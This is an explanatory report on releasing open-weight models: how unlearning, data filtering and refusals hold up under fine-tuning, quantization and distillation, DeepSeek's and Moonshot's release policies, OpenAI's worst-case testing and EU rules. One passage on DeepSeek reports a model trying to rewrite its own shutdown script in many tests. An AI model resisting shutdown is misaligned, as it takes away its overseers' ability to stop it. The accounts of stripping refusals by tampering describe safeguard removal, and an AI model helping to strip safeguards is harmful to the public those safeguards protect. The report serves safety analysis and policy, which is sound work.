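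A real developer has no oracle, so Lee and colleagues used ordinary unlearned models as teachers. They applied three unlearning methods and distilled each resulting model into a new student model of the same size. The students relearned the removed skills more slowly than their teachers, and in some cases almost as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. The benefit was limited when the teacher had unlearned poorly. In arithmetic, the least successful method left its model with 62 percent accuracy on the skills it should keep and 6.8 percent on those it should lose, compared with 80 percent and 1.3 percent for the best method.

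Training a student from random weights is expensive. The researchers therefore developed a cheaper method, UNDO, which damages a copy of the unlearned model and then repairs it by distillation. The damaged weights are

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}}+\alpha\beta N$$

Here $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets its strength, and $\alpha$, now a measure of damage, runs from 0 (no change) to 1 (none of the old weights left). More damage made the forgetting last longer, but it also made the repair take longer. An $\alpha$ of 0.2 was enough to help for Korean, while arithmetic needed at least 0.55. The strongest setting matched a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data and used 60 to 80 percent of the computing power.

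The evidence is weaker for realistic models. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B after unlearning hazardous knowledge of biology and cybersecurity. The knowledge returned more slowly in every case, but the score on a general knowledge test fell by an average of 4.88 percent, and other methods had similar trade-offs. The researchers blame too little repair, since they distilled on only 0.015 percent as much text as was used in pretraining.

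UNDO resembles pruning or linearizing a model and then healing it by distillation. If engineers started with an unlearned model and used it as the teacher, the conversion might make the forgetting more durable. But UNDO damages the whole network, whereas pruning and linearization leave many weights untouched, and those could still hold the knowledge. Using the model from before the unlearning as the teacher could also restore the knowledge if the training text covered the subject.

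Quantization can undo unlearning. It keeps the weights close to their previous values, but unlearning may have changed them so little that rounding erases the change. Distillation into a fresh student tends to preserve unlearning because the student copies only the outputs, which unlearning has changed a lot. The risks are reversed for refusal. Rounding to 4 bits usually preserves most refusals, but a fresh student may never learn to refuse. It might therefore try to answer every harmful request but lack the knowledge to do so usefully.

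### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI, the company behind the KDA layers, tried removing data from a far larger model in October 2026. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as a version of the open-weight Kimi K3 with much more post-training. Kimi K3 has about 2.8 trillion parameters and scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, a test of attacking software, in an outside evaluation on the NIST website. The evaluation ranked it above the most cyber-capable open-weight model of June 2026.

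The newsletter writer Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot noticed its model became better at exploiting software flaws as post-training grew. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the mid-training data, used between pretraining and post-training, and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning. For the open release, Maier writes, it removed both but kept general coding tasks. It did not repeat the pretraining, according to the Korean summary *Kimi K3.1 Pro 출시* (2026), so the intervention was narrower than the one in *Deep Ignorance*.

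Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the removal. In its in-house test, a model must write working attacks on recently disclosed flaws in programs such as the Linux kernel, with the software's usual protections on. Within three attempts, the unfiltered version solved 90.5 percent of the tasks and the released model 81.0 percent.

Allowing three attempts may make the difference look smaller than it is. If every task were equally hard and the attempts were independent, these scores would correspond to success rates of about 54 and 43 percent per attempt. The released model is still highly capable, and Maier notes that it is much better at these tasks than Kimi K3. Moonshot said it aimed only to keep the released model behind closed models that had been public for at least three months.

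One likely reason for the small effect is that attacking software uses the same skills as ordinary programming, which Moonshot wanted to keep. A test of specialised biology depends more on particular facts, which a filter can remove with less damage to other abilities. Other developers are working on the same problem. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) lists separating dangerous capabilities from general intelligence as one of the company's research aims.

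Moonshot does not appear to have tested whether retraining would restore the lost ability. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reports that the weights have been on Hugging Face since early November, so outside researchers can now test this. Quantization is unlikely to restore the ability, because Moonshot left the data out of training instead of making small edits afterwards that rounding could erase. Further training on security tasks might well restore it, since the unfiltered build shows what such data adds. That training would be expensive for a model of this size, and an attacker would gain little because the release already solves four-fifths of the tasks.

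## What release policies assume about modified models

Before publishing a model's weights, a developer can test the model as released or test versions that users could make by modifying it. The results can differ widely. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's average harmfulness score was 0.35 after fine-tuning on harmless data and 0.85 after malicious tampering. A developer with a limit of 0.6 would release this model if it expected only harmless fine-tuning, but not if it expected tampering.

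If $R(\theta)$ is the risk from a model with weights $\theta$, the risk from the worst version someone could make is

$$R_{\text{worst}}(B)=\max_{m:\ \text{cost}(m)\le B}R\bigl(m(\theta)\bigr)$$

Here $m$ is a modification, such as fine-tuning or quantization, and $B$ is the most that the person making it can spend. Leaving the model unchanged counts as a modification that costs nothing, so $R_{\text{worst}}$ is never below $R(\theta)$. A developer that measures only $R(\theta)$ has to keep it far enough below the limit to allow for whatever modification might add.

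### DeepSeek's tiers

DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its risk policy on 3 December 2026. The company offers its models as a hosted service and as downloads, mostly under the permissive MIT licence. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the new policy requires separate approval for each channel, so a model that DeepSeek clears for its website may still not qualify for download.

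DeepSeek's policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. DeepSeek compares each new model with the strongest open-weight model and the leading closed ones, then assigns it a tier in each area. As TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) points out, overall benchmark rankings don't decide the tier. A model with average general ability could still be in the top tier for cyberattacks.

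| Tier | Level in a given risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Normal safety evaluation |
| L2 | At or above that model, but below the leading closed models | Red-line analysis, strict mitigation, approval by an internal ethics committee, and consideration of a staged release |
| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | Committee approval and a red-line analysis that documents a sufficient safety margin |

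A red line marks a level of risk that DeepSeek would not accept. The company took its red lines from a framework by Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. DeepSeek relies on expert judgment instead of fixed numerical limits and, as ChinaTechNews notes, does not commit to publishing its full analyses of the safety margin. Outsiders therefore can't check how wide the margin is or whether it allows for fine-tuning.

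Every model that DeepSeek considers for open release must also be tested without guardrails, the filters the company runs on its own servers. The test is meant to approximate the model's condition once outsiders have the weights, according to *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛*, a Beijing News report (赵, 2026). In an outside evaluation that Concordia AI published a week earlier, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40 percent of tests without the company's guardrails and in 12 percent with them.

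But switching off the filters leaves the safety training in place. The test shows how the model behaves when it is downloaded, before anyone fine-tunes it. None of the detailed press accounts of the policy mentions a test of a fine-tuned, quantized or otherwise modified version. The longest, by 程 (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, lists the evaluations: what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available in that channel reduce the risk enough. Fine-tuning can change the answers to the last two questions very cheaply.

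Modification affects the first question less, because removing refusals does not give a model new knowledge. But refusals can lower a model's score on tasks it could do. Suppose a new model scores 35 on a hacking test because it refuses half of the tasks, and would score 70 if it attempted them all. The strongest open-weight model scores 40 as released and 60 without refusals. The new model belongs in L1 if the models are compared as released, but at least in L2 if they are compared without refusals. To place models reliably, DeepSeek would have to remove the refusals from both before comparing them.

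For L2 models, the policy requires DeepSeek to prefer safeguards that still work after release. This condition fits the research on modification well. It rules out relying on server filters, and it should also rule out relying on refusal, which has repeatedly proved easy to remove. Of the measures 程 describes for making the model itself safer, filtering the pretraining data has the best evidence, from O'Brien and colleagues' experiments.

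Comparing each model with its competitors also allows a DeepSeek model to move from L2 to L1 without becoming any safer. This can happen when another company releases a stronger open-weight model, because L1 is based on the reasoning that a weaker model adds little for an attacker who can already download a stronger one. DeepSeek plans to record each release's cumulative contribution to risk as well as its marginal one, which might catch a gradual rise.

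The policy may not stay as published. *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), from the Shanghai news site 观察者网, reports that the document had disappeared from DeepSeek's website by 4 December, so the article relies on copies that users had saved.

### OpenAI's test of a modified model

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tested a worst case in which a well-equipped attacker modifies the model. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues describe the work in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025). They fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, with its refusals removed. For biology, they trained it on tasks related to creating threats, with access to web browsing. For cybersecurity, they trained it to solve hacking challenges in a programming environment.

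The fine-tuned gpt-oss did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had rated below its "High" level of risk in both areas. The fine-tuned model did slightly better than existing open-weight models in some biology tests but did not substantially advance what open models could do. These findings contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

This kind of test also covers much of what a conversion could do. If a developer judges a model acceptable with no refusals, a user who quantizes it and removes a tenth of its refusals cannot raise the risk above the level the developer accepted. The developer doesn't need to predict which of dozens of rounding methods will weaken refusal in which model.

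It does not cover everything. A safeguard that works by suppressing knowledge can fail in a conversion even if it withstands fine-tuning, so the necessary tests depend on what the developer is relying on:

| Reason for considering the release safe | Modified versions to test |
|---|---|
| The model lacks dangerous abilities | Strong fine-tuning for those abilities, with refusals removed |
| The developer filtered the pretraining data | Further training on the missing subject, and use with documents in the prompt |
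| The developer made the model unlearn the subject | 4-bit copies made by several methods, and retraining |
| The model has a defence against tampering | Long fine-tuning at several learning rates, before and after each common conversion |
| The model refuses harmful requests | Ordinary fine-tuning and common conversions, for accidental loss only |

The last row cannot support a claim about deliberate misuse, because every open-weight model that Hossain and colleagues tested gave harmful answers after tampering.

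OpenAI's comparison will also become outdated. It measured gpt-oss against the models, training methods and software tools of mid-2025, but people can keep fine-tuning the released weights with whatever becomes available later. In the formula, the same $B$ achieves more each year. A developer could allow for this by requiring a wider margin for released weights than for a hosted model, which it can withdraw.

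Other bodies have recommended tests like OpenAI's. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) argues that auditors cannot assess the risks of modification by sending a model requests and checking its answers. It recommends giving them full access so they can measure what the model can do after adversarial fine-tuning. The Singapore Consensus contains a similar recommendation for developers. But there is little sign of such testing in the two most prominent recent cases from China. Accounts of DeepSeek's policy don't mention adversarial fine-tuning, and Moonshot does not appear to have tried it on Kimi K3.1 Pro.

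Cost may be part of the reason. Removing refusals is cheap, but drawing out a model's full ability in biology or hacking takes specialist data, expert staff and a lot of computing power. Few developers have as many of these resources as OpenAI. A developer that fine-tunes the model poorly will underestimate the risk, and its report may look much like a careful developer's.

### When a modifier becomes a provider in the EU

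DeepSeek and OpenAI set rules for their own releases, while the European Union has to decide when someone who modifies another company's model takes on legal duties for it. Its AI Act requires the "provider" of a general-purpose AI model to document the model and publish a summary of its training data, among other duties. Providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms to areas such as public health or security. The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations.

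Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, someone who modifies a model becomes a provider only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold for such a change is a modification that uses a third of the computing power used to train the original model. A new provider's duties cover only the modification, so it would document its own training data but not the original developer's.

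Conversions usually fall far below this threshold. A common estimate puts the cost of training at

$$C\approx 6ND$$

operations, where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. Distillation adds about $2ND$ because the teacher also has to read the text. Chen and colleagues linearized models from Alibaba's Qwen3 family with 2.3 billion tokens, and Alibaba had trained the originals on about 36 trillion. The conversion's share of the original computation is therefore roughly

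$$\frac{8N\times 2.3\times10^{9}}{6N\times 36\times10^{12}}\approx 0.000085$$

or 0.0085 percent. Counting only tokens, it is 0.0064 percent. To reach one third, the engineers would have needed about 9 trillion tokens, some 3,900 times as many as they used.

The same calculation for other modifications shows how poorly computing power tracks safety:

| Modification | Size relative to the original training | Above one third? |
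|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning Llama-2 on ten harmful examples | Almost nothing | No |
| Linearizing a 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model | Under 0.005% of the text | No |
| Linearizing Qwen3 with 2.3 billion tokens | About 0.0085% of the computation | No |
| Turning Qwen3-0.6B into a mixture of experts with 5 trillion tokens | 14% of the text | Only if each token takes more than 2.4 times as much computation |
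| Making unlearning durable with the strongest setting of UNDO | 60–80% of the computation for retraining from scratch | Yes |

The smallest modification in the table badly damaged Llama-2's refusals in Qi and colleagues' 2023 tests. The largest, UNDO, is a safety measure. Researchers have used it only on small models, which the AI Act's duties may not cover, but a company that used it to make another developer's large model safer would cross the threshold.

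The threshold makes sense for its main purpose, because thousands of people fine-tune models for ordinary tasks and it would be unreasonable to require a provider's paperwork from each of them. A modification that takes a third of the original computation probably produces what is effectively a new model. If a modifier can't find out how much computation the original took, the guidelines use a third of the general thresholds instead, which is about $3.3\times10^{24}$ operations for a model with systemic risk and $3.3\times10^{22}$ for others. Linearizing Qwen3-8B with 2.3 billion tokens would take about $1.5\times10^{20}$ operations.

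Because the threshold is only indicative, a modification that takes little compute might still count if it significantly changed the model's systemic risk. Someone who removed the refusals from a highly capable model could arguably meet this test with a few minutes of training. Whether the change is significant depends on the baseline. The risk rises sharply compared with the model as released, but if the original developer had already assumed that people would remove the refusals, as OpenAI did, the modification adds nothing to the risk the developer assessed. The guidelines don't give a numerical measure for such cases.

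Systemic risk also concerns only very large models. By the formula above, training Qwen3-8B took about $1.7\times10^{24}$ operations, a sixth of the level at which the Act presumes systemic risk. Most experiments on conversion and refusal used models of this size or smaller. An engineer who accidentally weakens the refusals of an 8-billion-parameter model will therefore probably not become its provider by either route.

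That leaves most of the responsibility with the original developer. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers of models with systemic risk to make their safeguards robust enough for the way they release the model, including against attacks such as fine-tuning. This standard is demanding for open weights because enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard. A developer that publishes the weights of such a model therefore has to show that its abilities are acceptable without safeguards.

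### Positions on open release

Participants in the debate over open weights disagree about which models should be open and what evidence a developer should need before publishing one. Few want to ban open weights.

The strongest experimental evidence supports the view that developers should assume refusal will disappear. Malicious fine-tuning has worked on every undefended model tested, it is cheap, and one person can do it and share the result with others. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also says that a developer can't revoke access or update the safeguards after releasing the weights, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026). On this view, an estimate of what a determined attacker could do should not count on refusal, however well the model scores on the day of release.

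The danger of a release also depends on what the model can do and how well others can defend against it, so this argument alone does not show that a release is too dangerous. In a July 2026 statement, Anthropic worries that biology may have a "strong attacker-defender asymmetry". A capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while developing and distributing a defence would take years even if all went well. Anthropic wants tests before release to settle such questions and calls for safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. How useful this would be for open models depends on whether the tests include fine-tuned versions.

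Supporters of open weights can point to existing benefits. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter of 24 July, compares them with open-source software, which now supports most of the internet and is used by the US military and federal agencies for critical work. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the arrival of Moonshot's Kimi K3 prompted the letter, and its signatories include Nvidia, Meta, Google, OpenAI and dozens of other companies. DeepSeek's policy adds that local copies keep data under the user's control, and that defenders can adapt them and depend less on a single supplier.

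Safety research is one of the clearest examples of work that depends on open weights. Cao and colleagues had to read the hidden states of fine-tuned models to find that they still recognise harmful requests, and Kaya needed the weights to reverse a rounding error. Most of what researchers know about how conversion weakens refusal comes from open models.

Supporters of open release can also argue that accidental losses are repairable, as Dhoka and colleagues showed for a pruned model and Chen and colleagues for a quantized one. But someone first has to notice the loss, and a repaired copy does not replace the damaged ones that people have already downloaded. Repair also does not help against someone who wanted the refusals gone. The comparison with software has the same weakness. When a maintainer fixes a dangerous flaw, the old version becomes less useful to attackers as people install the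 update, but releasing a new version of a model leaves the old one just as useful for misuse.

A third approach is to release a model in stages. A developer might begin with a hosted service, then give the weights to vetted researchers, and publish them only if no serious problems turn up. In the first stage, the developer can observe real misuse while it can still respond. In the second, outside experts can fine-tune, quantize and prune the model before anyone else does. Defenders could also use the model to find and fix software flaws before attackers can download it. DeepSeek's policy requires the company only to consider a staged release for L2 models.

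Staged release limits what an attacker can eventually do only if the developer is willing to stop before publishing the weights. If publication follows automatically after a few months, the early stages just give defenders more time. Each additional person with access to the weights also makes a leak more likely. Delay also disadvantages legitimate users, particularly those who can't send their data to an outside company.

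The two sides agree on more than the dispute suggests. In his July statement, Amodei called open models without dangerous capabilities "a public good", and DeepSeek, which is committed to open weights, now accepts that it should hold some models back. They disagree mainly over who decides that a capability is dangerous. Critics, including Trump administration adviser David Sacks, warn of regulatory capture, in which safety rules entrench the largest companies. As Axios notes, developers of closed models stand to gain from closer scrutiny of open ones. That is a good reason to want independent tests with published methods, but it doesn't make the experimental results on fine-tuning less reliable.

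### What developers and model hubs could do now

Accidental loss of refusal is an easier problem, and developers can reduce it without agreeing on release policy. For example, they can publish official quantized versions of their models. Users can't predict how a given 4-bit method will affect refusal and rarely have the means to test it, but a developer can compare several methods and publish the version that best preserves both ability and refusal.

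OpenAI stored most of gpt-oss's weights in MXFP4, a 4-bit format, and used that format during post-training. Users who run the standard download therefore get the version that OpenAI safety-trained and tested, with no later rounding step to weaken it. Post-training a model in its release format is probably the most reliable way to avoid losses from quantization.

Official copies can't cover every use, because people whose computers have less memory will still make 2- and 3-bit versions, which are the most likely to lose refusals or stop working. Xu and colleagues found that a server setting, the format of the key-value cache, can also weaken refusal, even at 8 bits. Developers should therefore list the cache formats they have tested and include the correct chat template in every file.

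Model developers could also publish safety data for healing. The best evidence that this would help is Dhoka and colleagues' experiment, in which a pruned model regained its refusals only when the healing data included safety examples. In the simplest runs, those examples made up a sixth of one million tokens, whereas Chen and colleagues' linearization used 2.3 billion tokens. Engineers would have little reason to leave out such a small addition if it came with the model.

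The dataset's contents need care, because even replies to unsafe prompts can make a student less safe, as they did in Zhang and colleagues' tests. A good dataset would contain the original model's own answers, which seem to disrupt a student less than text in another style. It should pair harmful requests with harmless ones that look similar, because healing can also restore or worsen excessive caution. It should also cover several languages, since a conversion can weaken refusal more in some than in others. Researchers have not yet tested such a dataset on a linearized model, where the need may be greatest.

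Someone still has to check the result, and buyers need to be able to see it, which few of the model cards in Han and Takahashi's survey would allow. A model hub such as Hugging Face could ask publishers of converted and fine-tuned models for a short set of results:

| Result on the model card | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Refusal rate on harmful requests, for the original and the new version | A general loss of refusal |
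| Share of the original's refusals that became answers | Losses that gains elsewhere hide |
| Refusal rate on harmless requests that look harmful | Excessive caution |
| Share of unusable replies | A model that seems safe because it is broken |
| Number format, chat template and any further training | Likely causes of a change |

About 400 harmful requests would be enough for such a comparison, by Singh's formula. Every publisher should use the same requests, judge and generation settings, since results from different tests are hard to compare. Publishers who want to draw conclusions about their method should also repeat the test on more than one training run, though the result for the specific file matters more to a buyer.

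Publishers might skip the tests or report only flattering numbers, so it would be better if the hub ran the tests itself. The computing time looks manageable. Cao and colleagues needed half an hour to fine-tune and test a far larger model. Even at that rate, testing all 2,688 derivatives that Han and Takahashi collected would take 56 days on one processor, or less than a day on 64. Given Patodiya's survey of broken files, the hub could start with an even simpler check of whether a model works at all.

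Public scores could help people find models that no longer refuse, but many publishers of such models already advertise this. A hub could keep some of its test requests private to make it harder to train a model for the test. It could also clearly label untested models so that people don't trust them just because their names resemble the original's.

The original developer can make this easier by publishing results that others can reproduce. DeepSeek's policy already requires each new model card to include a statement summarizing the evaluation results and the reasons for release. If the statement also gave refusal rates for the 8-bit and 4-bit copies, along with the prompts and settings used to measure them, everyone who converts the model would have a baseline for comparison.
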